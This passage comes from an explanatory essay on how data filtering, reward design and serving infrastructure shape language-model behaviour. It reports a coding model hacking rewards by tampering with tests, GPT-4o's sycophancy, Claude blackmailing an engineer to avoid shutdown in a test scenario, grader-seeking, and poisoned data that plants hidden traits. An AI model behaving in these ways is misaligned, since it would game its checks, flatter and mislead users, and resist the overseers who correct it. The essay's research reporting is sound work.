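where M is the rest of the mix and L is the prediction loss after training. The vertical bar means "given". In the example, the web lessons are worth 100 given nothing else and 40 given the textbooks, and neither figure is *the* value of the web lessons.

Microsoft AI measures both kinds of value. In a single-source ablation, it trains a network from scratch on a mix in which one dataset makes up half. In a ladder ablation, it tests the dataset within the full mix at several network sizes. The single-source test can mislead if it uses only what remains of the dataset after the drop order is applied. The best web lessons may well be the ones that also appeared in textbooks. If those were dropped from the web collection, the result would understate the collection's value.

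Something similar happens in the company's code data. One dataset contains commits (saved changes to a program) and another contains pull requests (proposed groups of commits, with the discussion about them). The pipeline deletes a commit from the first dataset if it belongs to a pull request in the second. An engineer who later removed the second dataset to measure the effect of the discussions would therefore remove those commits too.

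### Taking knowledge out

Developers also use data pipelines as a safety measure. If a network is never trained on text about a dangerous subject, it should be hard to get knowledge of that subject out of it, even for someone who has a copy of the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training networks with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could have dangerous uses. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The filtered networks did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about background knowledge related to biological threats, scoring at chance in one version of the test.

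The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back through *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller dataset. The filtered networks substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

That is a large relative improvement, but the absolute cost of undoing the filter is low. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it would take under $100 of computing for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the computing is cheap, but suggest that the data would be the main obstacle. The dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

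Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on networks that model proteins instead of language. Leaving viral proteins out of pre-training made the networks worse at predictions about viruses, with little effect on other proteins. The gap grew with network size, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins closed it. Fine-tuning the largest network, which had 3 billion parameters, cost at most about $80.

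Filtering training data seems to work better when it removes individual words and phrases rather than whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by removing medical content as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With word and phrase filtering, their largest network, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered network trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

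Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by using the removed documents to train against medical knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the network worse at predicting medical text. In a network with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to restore medical prediction to the unfiltered level, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone. Performance on general text hardly changed. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the network's pre-training data.

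These recovery figures are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the network predicts medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues tested question answering. Some of the early recovery that Glarou and Jaggi measured may just be the network adapting to the style of medical articles. Within each language study, though, changes made during pre-training were harder to undo than the removal of knowledge afterwards.

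Filtering affects what a network learns, but a deployed system can give it information from other sources. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered networks used it and did well. A filtered network with a search tool might therefore have access to most of what was filtered out.

### From knowledge to behaviour

Filtering is less reliable for removing behaviour than for removing facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which removing toxic text from pre-training data sometimes made the finished, safety-trained model easier to provoke. They suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, most of which a filter can catch, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge anyway. A network may also need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

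Rathi and Radford checked whether this problem would arise with medicine. They trained their networks to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The network whose pre-training data had medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered network did, with no notable rise in other refusals. But the network whose data had whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Both filters targeted the same subject, and both networks had the same refusal training afterwards. Their explanation is that the first network only had to separate words it had learned from words it hadn't. If so, the result of post-training depended on whether the pre-training filter removed words or documents.

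Developers can also add text to the pre-training data to influence a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. The networks behaved worse when trained on more documents about badly behaved AI, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores, which measure behaviour at odds with what people want from the model, from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not erase them. Pre-training can therefore create a disposition that later training has to build on or counteract, although the evidence comes from networks far smaller than frontier models.

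Training data can influence a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the data. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the original example, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) found the same effect under a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning.

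*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reviews research that may explain why fine-tuning on insecure code affects conversations about other subjects. According to this research, different fine-tuning datasets push models towards a shared internal representation of general misalignment. This general solution fits the training data more stably than a narrow one would, and it had more influence in pre-training. If this is right, the insecure code has such broad effects partly because of the data the model was pre-trained on.

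Reading a dataset can also mislead people about its effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained on false statements about hazardous biology, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further, but scores on their knowledge tests often went up. They suspect that even false text made the network familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Traits that a reader cannot find

A model can pick up a trait from a dataset that contains no sign of it, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats, and asked it for its favourite animal. The student sometimes shared the teacher's preference.

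One hypothesis is that outputs are entangled inside the network, so an adjustment that makes certain digits more likely also makes certain unrelated words more likely. Earlier work found that a trait passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same weights. The same list of numbers could therefore pass a trait to one network but not to another, and reading the list would not show which network would acquire it.

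Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student model, fine-tuned to prefer wolves under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt. Under the default prompt for Qwen, the model it was built from, the same student mentioned wolves in 0.9% of its answers.

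The title of that paper may overstate its finding. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, also saw a trait pass through number lists when they trained all the weights, though in most of those runs it vanished as training continued. They agree that the training method matters. In their test, the trait did not pass through the numbers when they used a simpler optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight adjustments).

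Their main finding, from November 2026, is that *poisoned* data, which is built to give a model some hidden trait, can have little effect alone but become harmful when someone adds clean data. In a harmless version of the experiment, the trait was answering in German. A model trained only on the poisoned data never did so. After the researchers added clean data, it answered in German 72% of the time in one context and never in the others they tested. In another experiment, replacing most of the poisoned data with clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers in one context from 6.7% to 15.7%.

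Clarke and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. If two features always occur together, training cannot determine which of them goes with the trait. Clean data in which only one of the features occurs can resolve this ambiguity. The poisoned data has almost no effect on its own but a large effect when combined with the clean data. Overlapping datasets, by contrast, have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

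Clarke and colleagues' result does not show that clean data is generally dangerous. They cite a subliminal learning experiment in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the effect. Their own language experiments fine-tuned two small models on data made for the purpose, and they did not test pre-training. But their result does refute the assumption that dilution always helps, so a dataset should not be declared safe just because a model trained on it alone behaves well.

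Screening the contents has limits too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) reported that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model trained on it.

### In the weights, but hard to foresee

All these effects, like other effects of training, are stored in the weights. That supports the view that a model's abilities and character belong to the network, at least in the sense that they are located there. Even the dependence on a system prompt fits this view, since the weights determine how the network responds to each prompt.

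But knowing where a trait sits does not help much with predicting it. In the German experiment, a reviewer would have found no German in the number lists, and training a test model on the poisoned lists alone would not have produced a German speaker. To predict the result, the reviewer would have needed to know about the other data, the starting weights and the training method. Raffel's description of frontier laboratories suggests that semi-isolated teams might each check their own datasets. If so, every team could approve its own data and the combination could still produce an unwanted trait.

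Researchers are trying to make such predictions. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), for example, is an attempt to predict misalignment from training data. The more direct check is to train on the actual mix and test the resulting network. This takes much more compute than inspecting a dataset, and it can still miss a trait like the German one if the testers never try the context that brings it out.

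## What post-training rewards teach, intended or not

In post-training, developers try to give a network traits such as careful reasoning, a pleasant manner or a refusal to help with weapons. The network often learns more than they intended, and sometimes less.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the network on examples of good answers, and the network learns whatever those examples have in common, including habits of wording that nobody chose. Reinforcement learning teaches it whatever tends to go with a high score among the answers it already sometimes gives.

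### Why reward signals do not simply add

Developers usually use more than one signal. One might check whether an answer is correct, while another predicts whether people will like it. Adding the scores with fixed weights seems natural, and it suggests that a signal weighted 0.2 always has a fifth of the influence of one weighted 1.

The arithmetic of training doesn't work that way. Microsoft AI based its recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 on a common method called GRPO, in which the network answers the same question many times and the software compares the answers with one another. Each answer gets an *advantage*:

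A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Here R is the answer's total reward, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over all the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a flattering one earns a bonus of 0.2 (the numbers are invented). The network gives four answers, and the second and fourth are flattering.

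| Group | Total rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| First two right, last two wrong | 1, 1.2, 0, 0.2 | +0.78, +1.18, −1.18, −0.78 |
| All four right | 1, 1.2, 1, 1.2 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |

Flattery is worth 0.39 of advantage when two of the four answers are wrong, but 2 when all four are right, because nothing else then distinguishes them. A side reward can therefore gain influence as the network gets better at the main task, even if the developer never changes the reward weights. Microsoft AI trains only on problems that the network solves between 10% and 80% of the time, mainly because groups of answers that are nearly all right or all wrong provide little training signal. This rule should also limit the growing influence of side rewards.

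### Three specialists and one model

Microsoft AI trained three specialist networks from the same starting point so that its teams could work in parallel. One covered science, mathematics and competitive programming. Its rewards came from comparing its final answer with a known one, or from running its code against tests.

Another network specialised in agentic coding and tool use. Many of its tasks came from real software projects, in which it had to repair a bug and hidden tests determined the reward. It found ways to pass the tests without repairing the bug, which researchers call *reward hacking*. It looked up the original fix on the internet, searched the project's saved history for it, or tampered with the tests. The engineers restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. They say some methods, such as altering the testing software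 itself, remain hard to block.

Adding science and mathematics problems to the agentic training improved coding and tool use, but the agentic tasks did not affect performance on science and mathematics.

The remaining specialist, for helpfulness and safety, had the most complicated rewards because no program can check whether an answer is kind or wise. They came from three kinds of source:

- a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences
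- other language models acting as judges, usually with written criteria
- simple programs that check instructions such as "use fewer than 10 words"

Each source has its own bias. The judges' criteria tended to favour longer answers, so the engineers penalised answers outside an acceptable range of lengths. They chose a range because simply rewarding brevity would have taught the network to be terse. For factual questions, they gave confident, correct answers the highest reward, "I don't know" a neutral reward, and confident errors the largest penalty. If they had only penalised errors, the network could have improved its score by making fewer claims.

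A weighted average of rewards could not prevent a well-written harmful answer from coming out ahead overall. In an audit of answers that broke Microsoft AI's safety policy, the reward model still gave 87.8% of them at least 3 out of 5. The company instead checked safety first and gave any answer that broke the policy the minimum reward, however good it was otherwise. For some other prompts, it used a strict ranking of rewards, in which a less important reward counts only if all the answers in a group tie on the more important ones.

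A gate alone would encourage the network to refuse too much, since refusing is an easy way to stay within the policy. The training data therefore also included borderline requests that the network should answer, and the judges penalised unnecessary refusals. On its own benchmark, the company reports a better balance of safety and helpfulness than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight harm categories.

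To merge the three specialists, the engineers fine-tuned a single network on answers from all of them. Science and coding supplied 56% of the examples, agentic work 11%, and helpfulness and safety 33%. Measured in tokens, the shares were 89%, 9% and 2%, because solutions to hard problems are long. Microsoft AI found that this token imbalance did not harm helpfulness or safety, because the balance of examples mattered instead.

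A short final round of reinforcement learning improved safety, style and the handling of borderline requests. The engineers had to keep some science and coding problems in that round because training without them slowly worsened performance on complex reasoning, even though no reward favored worse reasoning.

### The update that flattered

OpenAI ran into a harder version of this problem with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. Its engineers would test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one updated model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them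 towards impulsive actions.

One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the button feedback probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

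The company's checks before the launch gave mixed evidence:

- Offline tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI relied on users' favourable response in a trial and launched the model. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which will improve if a reward has taught the model to seek approval.

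The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account puts more weight on the combination of changes, but it calls this an "early assessment" and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time. Although the thumbs-up signal is a plausible main cause, the published evidence doesn't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

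OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user trial results look good.

### The goblins

OpenAI had better evidence in a less serious case. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. An investigation into the model's verbal habits found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming, but mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause.

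ChatGPT users could choose from several personalities, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm about the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as ChatGPT's other responses.

The prompt could explain some of this, since a playful character might talk about goblins. To see whether training also played a part, the researchers compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

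That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions rose during training under the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. It also described a route by which later training could spread it further: engineers reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a rewarded habit becomes part of what the next network learns to copy. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

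OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, telling the model to avoid them. This suppresses the habit only in Codex and doesn't remove it from the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

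### How a habit can ride along with a reward

A trait doesn't need to earn a reward itself. It only has to appear more often in outputs that do. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. In its simplest form, the equation is

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures the trait in each output, and Δz is the change in its average. A training step multiplies each output's probability by w, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to have a larger w.

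The paper's first experiment uses a tiny artificial model rewarded only for the quality of its actions. The researchers gave the actions a second trait and varied its correlation with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation tracked both changes closely. Training could not produce the trait if no action had it to begin with.

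Small advantages in reward compound over training. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and each round of training increases the ratio of those answers to all others by 10%. After 50 rounds, about 54% of the answers would mention one. Real rewards are less steady, but the calculation helps explain how a preference too slight for a person to notice in any single score can produce a conspicuous habit.

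*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common, with the aim of removing those that favour misaligned traits. Until now, researchers have mostly argued about these pressures qualitatively.

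### Lessons that carry over, and lessons that don't

The goblins spread further than anyone wanted, but the effects of safety training more often don't spread far enough. Anthropic tested Claude 4 in a fictional scenario where it read company emails and learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure mainly to a gap in the training data. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tool use. When put in charge of an email account, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about AI and continued it the way such stories usually go. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

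As a first remedy, the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept the responses in which the AI behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those responses. They then measured how often the model misbehaved in three test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
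| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in situations very like the test, made only a modest difference. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons worked much better. The researchers generated these responses with instructions about honesty and respect for rules in the prompt, then removed them from the prompt before training.

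The advice data gave the more interesting result because it looks so little like the test. In those conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks it through with them. Training on this data matched the best result from the imitation dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. Much of the benefit came from one step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

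Training directly on dilemmas that imitated the test also made the test less informative. The trained models misbehaved less in the three scenarios but did not improve on separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

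In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one comparison, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats also helped, even though the tools were of no use there.

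The researchers acknowledge that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models and a finite set of tests, and that they can't fully explain why some of the methods work. They also don't expect good documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in a December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

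The same method can also work much better on one model than on another. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness brought broad improvements on alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b but got much weaker ones on other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough to teach the newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve.

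### Learning what the grader wants

Beyond particular habits, rewards might also teach a model to work out what its *grader* (the process that scores its outputs) will reward, and then do that. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A coding model that could fake a test result but refrains because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves well.

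Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model trying to please its grader usually behaves the same way as one trying to help its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

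The researchers gave the grader and the leadership opposite wishes because a helpful model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that everyone else likes it too. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test.

They applied the method to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, and the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late snapshot already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so most of its gap came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

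The trend was similar for morally neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader over users or leadership, while its choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

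These results cover coding tasks, and the o3 snapshots had no safety training. The effect also may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the original finding, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always produces a reward-seeker.

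Some evidence also comes from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

A wider variety of tasks may not fix this, even though a trick that works on one task will fail on others. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, with a fixed computing budget, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Every task reinforces the habit of working out what the grader rewards, while a trick specific to one kind of task gets a smaller share of the training as the number of kinds grows. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety can make reward-seeking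 reasoning dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that varied safety training helps. Variety favours strategies that work on every task, such as reward-seeking, but honest effort also works on nearly all of them. Training can select honest effort over reward-seeking only if the two lead to different behaviour on some tasks and the grader judges those tasks correctly. If the grader is wrong, training favours reward-seeking.

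### Tracing a trait and predicting it

The goblin investigation is encouraging evidence that a model's quirks can have findable causes, because OpenAI traced a strange word back to a specific reward. In principle, someone could have made the same comparison before training, by checking whether the Nerdy reward favoured answers that mention goblins, but nobody had a reason to try that word. The Price equation has the same limitation, since it gives the direction of change only for traits that someone has thought to measure.

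OpenAI could hardly have foreseen the goblins, but it can't use that excuse for GPT-4o's sycophancy. It knew about that risk and could have tested for it, both in the thumbs-up signal and in the combined model. It had no such test, and its testers sensed that something was wrong.

Even when we know where a trait came from, we may not know how to remove it. By the time GPT-5.5 was in training, the creatures were in its fine-tuning data, so removing the original reward would not have been enough. The Nerdy reward explains why the model talked about goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but not why the habit spread to other conversations when so much of Anthropic's training on imitation dilemmas failed to carry over. Nobody yet has a reliable way to predict which trained behaviors will spread.

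Until someone finds one, developers have to test the finished combination, and some of their tests need to work without anyone guessing the fault first. Comparing how often two versions of a model use each word would probably have revealed the goblins even if no one suspected them. It would have helped less with GPT-4o's flattery, which can take almost any wording and which many people in the trial seem to have enjoyed.

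## How training and serving infrastructure changes behaviour

Testing a finished model is useful only if the model behaves the same way when it runs elsewhere. Its behaviour is usually nearly the same, but the same weights can answer the same prompt differently on different machines, or on one machine a minute later.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Some of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate. At each step the network scores every possible token, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Many products also limit the draw to a shortlist. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring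 token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

A language model often doesn't give the same output for the same input, partly because of rounding. Computers store the model's numbers in *floating-point* formats, which keep a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to so large a number, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1.

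Rounding can change a network's answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a network is completing a sentence about where someone was born. The score for "Queens" is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04, while the score for "New" comes to 10.1 in any order. If the computer starts with 10.0 and adds the small contributions one at a time, each sum rounds back to 10.0, and "New" scores higher. If it adds the small contributions together first, they come to 0.16, the total rounds to 10.2, and "Queens" scores higher.

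| Order of addition for "Queens" | Score for "Queens" | Score for "New" | Token at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with 10.0, then add each 0.04 | 10.0 | 10.1 | "New" |
| Add the four small numbers, then 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.1 | "Queens" |

In the first order, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0, so all four contributions disappear. In the second, the contributions are added together first, making 0.16, and 10.16 rounds to 10.2. The chosen token then becomes part of the network's input. One answer continues from "New" and the other from "Queens", so the network is completing two different texts, which can diverge further with every token.

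The three-digit format is roughly comparable in precision to bf16, a common 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so real discrepancies tend to be smaller than in the example. But these discrepancies pass through dozens of layers and can still decide a near tie.

The order of addition can change between two identical requests because the server may process them in batches of different sizes. A *batch* is a group of requests that a server handles together to save time, and its size affects how the chip splits up its sums. Thinking Machines names the main cause in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison (2025)): "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". A person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service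 at that moment. A popular explanation is that a chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, following Thinking Machines, calls this mostly wrong, because a well-written program repeats its result exactly when it processes the same batch.

Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the addition routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the server ran more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a widely used serving program.

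Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are correct and the 80 answers need not reflect any difference in the network's knowledge. Variation matters more for agents, because an early choice of approach can determine whether a task succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Rounding may not explain all of this, since the programs an agent runs can also behave differently from one attempt to the next.

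Mixture-of-experts networks can greatly magnify a rounding difference. Each expert layer in Microsoft AI's network sends a token to 8 of 512 experts. If the eighth and ninth choices are almost tied, a rounding difference can swap them, and the token then passes through different parameters.

### Claude's three overlapping faults

In August and early September 2025, some users received worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the serving stack. The first complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. The company denied ever lowering quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

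The earliest fault was in request routing. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. *A postmortem of three recent issues* calls the routing "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. On other companies' platforms, the share peaked at only 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix by September 18.

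On August 25, Anthropic also misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. This affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. The company then added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

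The remaining fault traces back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The program calculated probabilities in bf16, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some operations to a 32-bit format to make them faster. Different steps could then rank different tokens highest, and the most probable token could be dropped. Engineers added a workaround.

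In late August 2025 Anthropic replaced the workaround with a more thorough repair, which exposed another compiler bug that the workaround had been hiding. This bug sometimes caused a fast, approximate method of finding the top k tokens to return the wrong ones. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. On September 12, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). The company reversed the repair and switched to an exact method with more precise arithmetic, which was slightly less efficient.

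Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to a postmortem passage that Willison quotes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

The fault would have been hard to detect in any case because it affected so few requests. Suppose a test sends one request per question and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server. Even if all those answers are wrong, the score falls by at most 0.8 points, about half the standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of one agent benchmark. A fault like this could easily go unnoticed in an average score while ruining some people's work. A test for a particular symptom, such as Thai characters in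 English answers, is much more likely to catch it.

Anthropic also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. A test on separate machines cannot detect a routing error between users and servers. Serving is not always the cause of complaints about quality, however. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that Anthropic quickly ruled it out in the spring of 2026.

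### When training and serving disagree

A numerical difference in serving can spoil an answer but leaves the weights alone. During reinforcement learning, similar differences can change the weights too.

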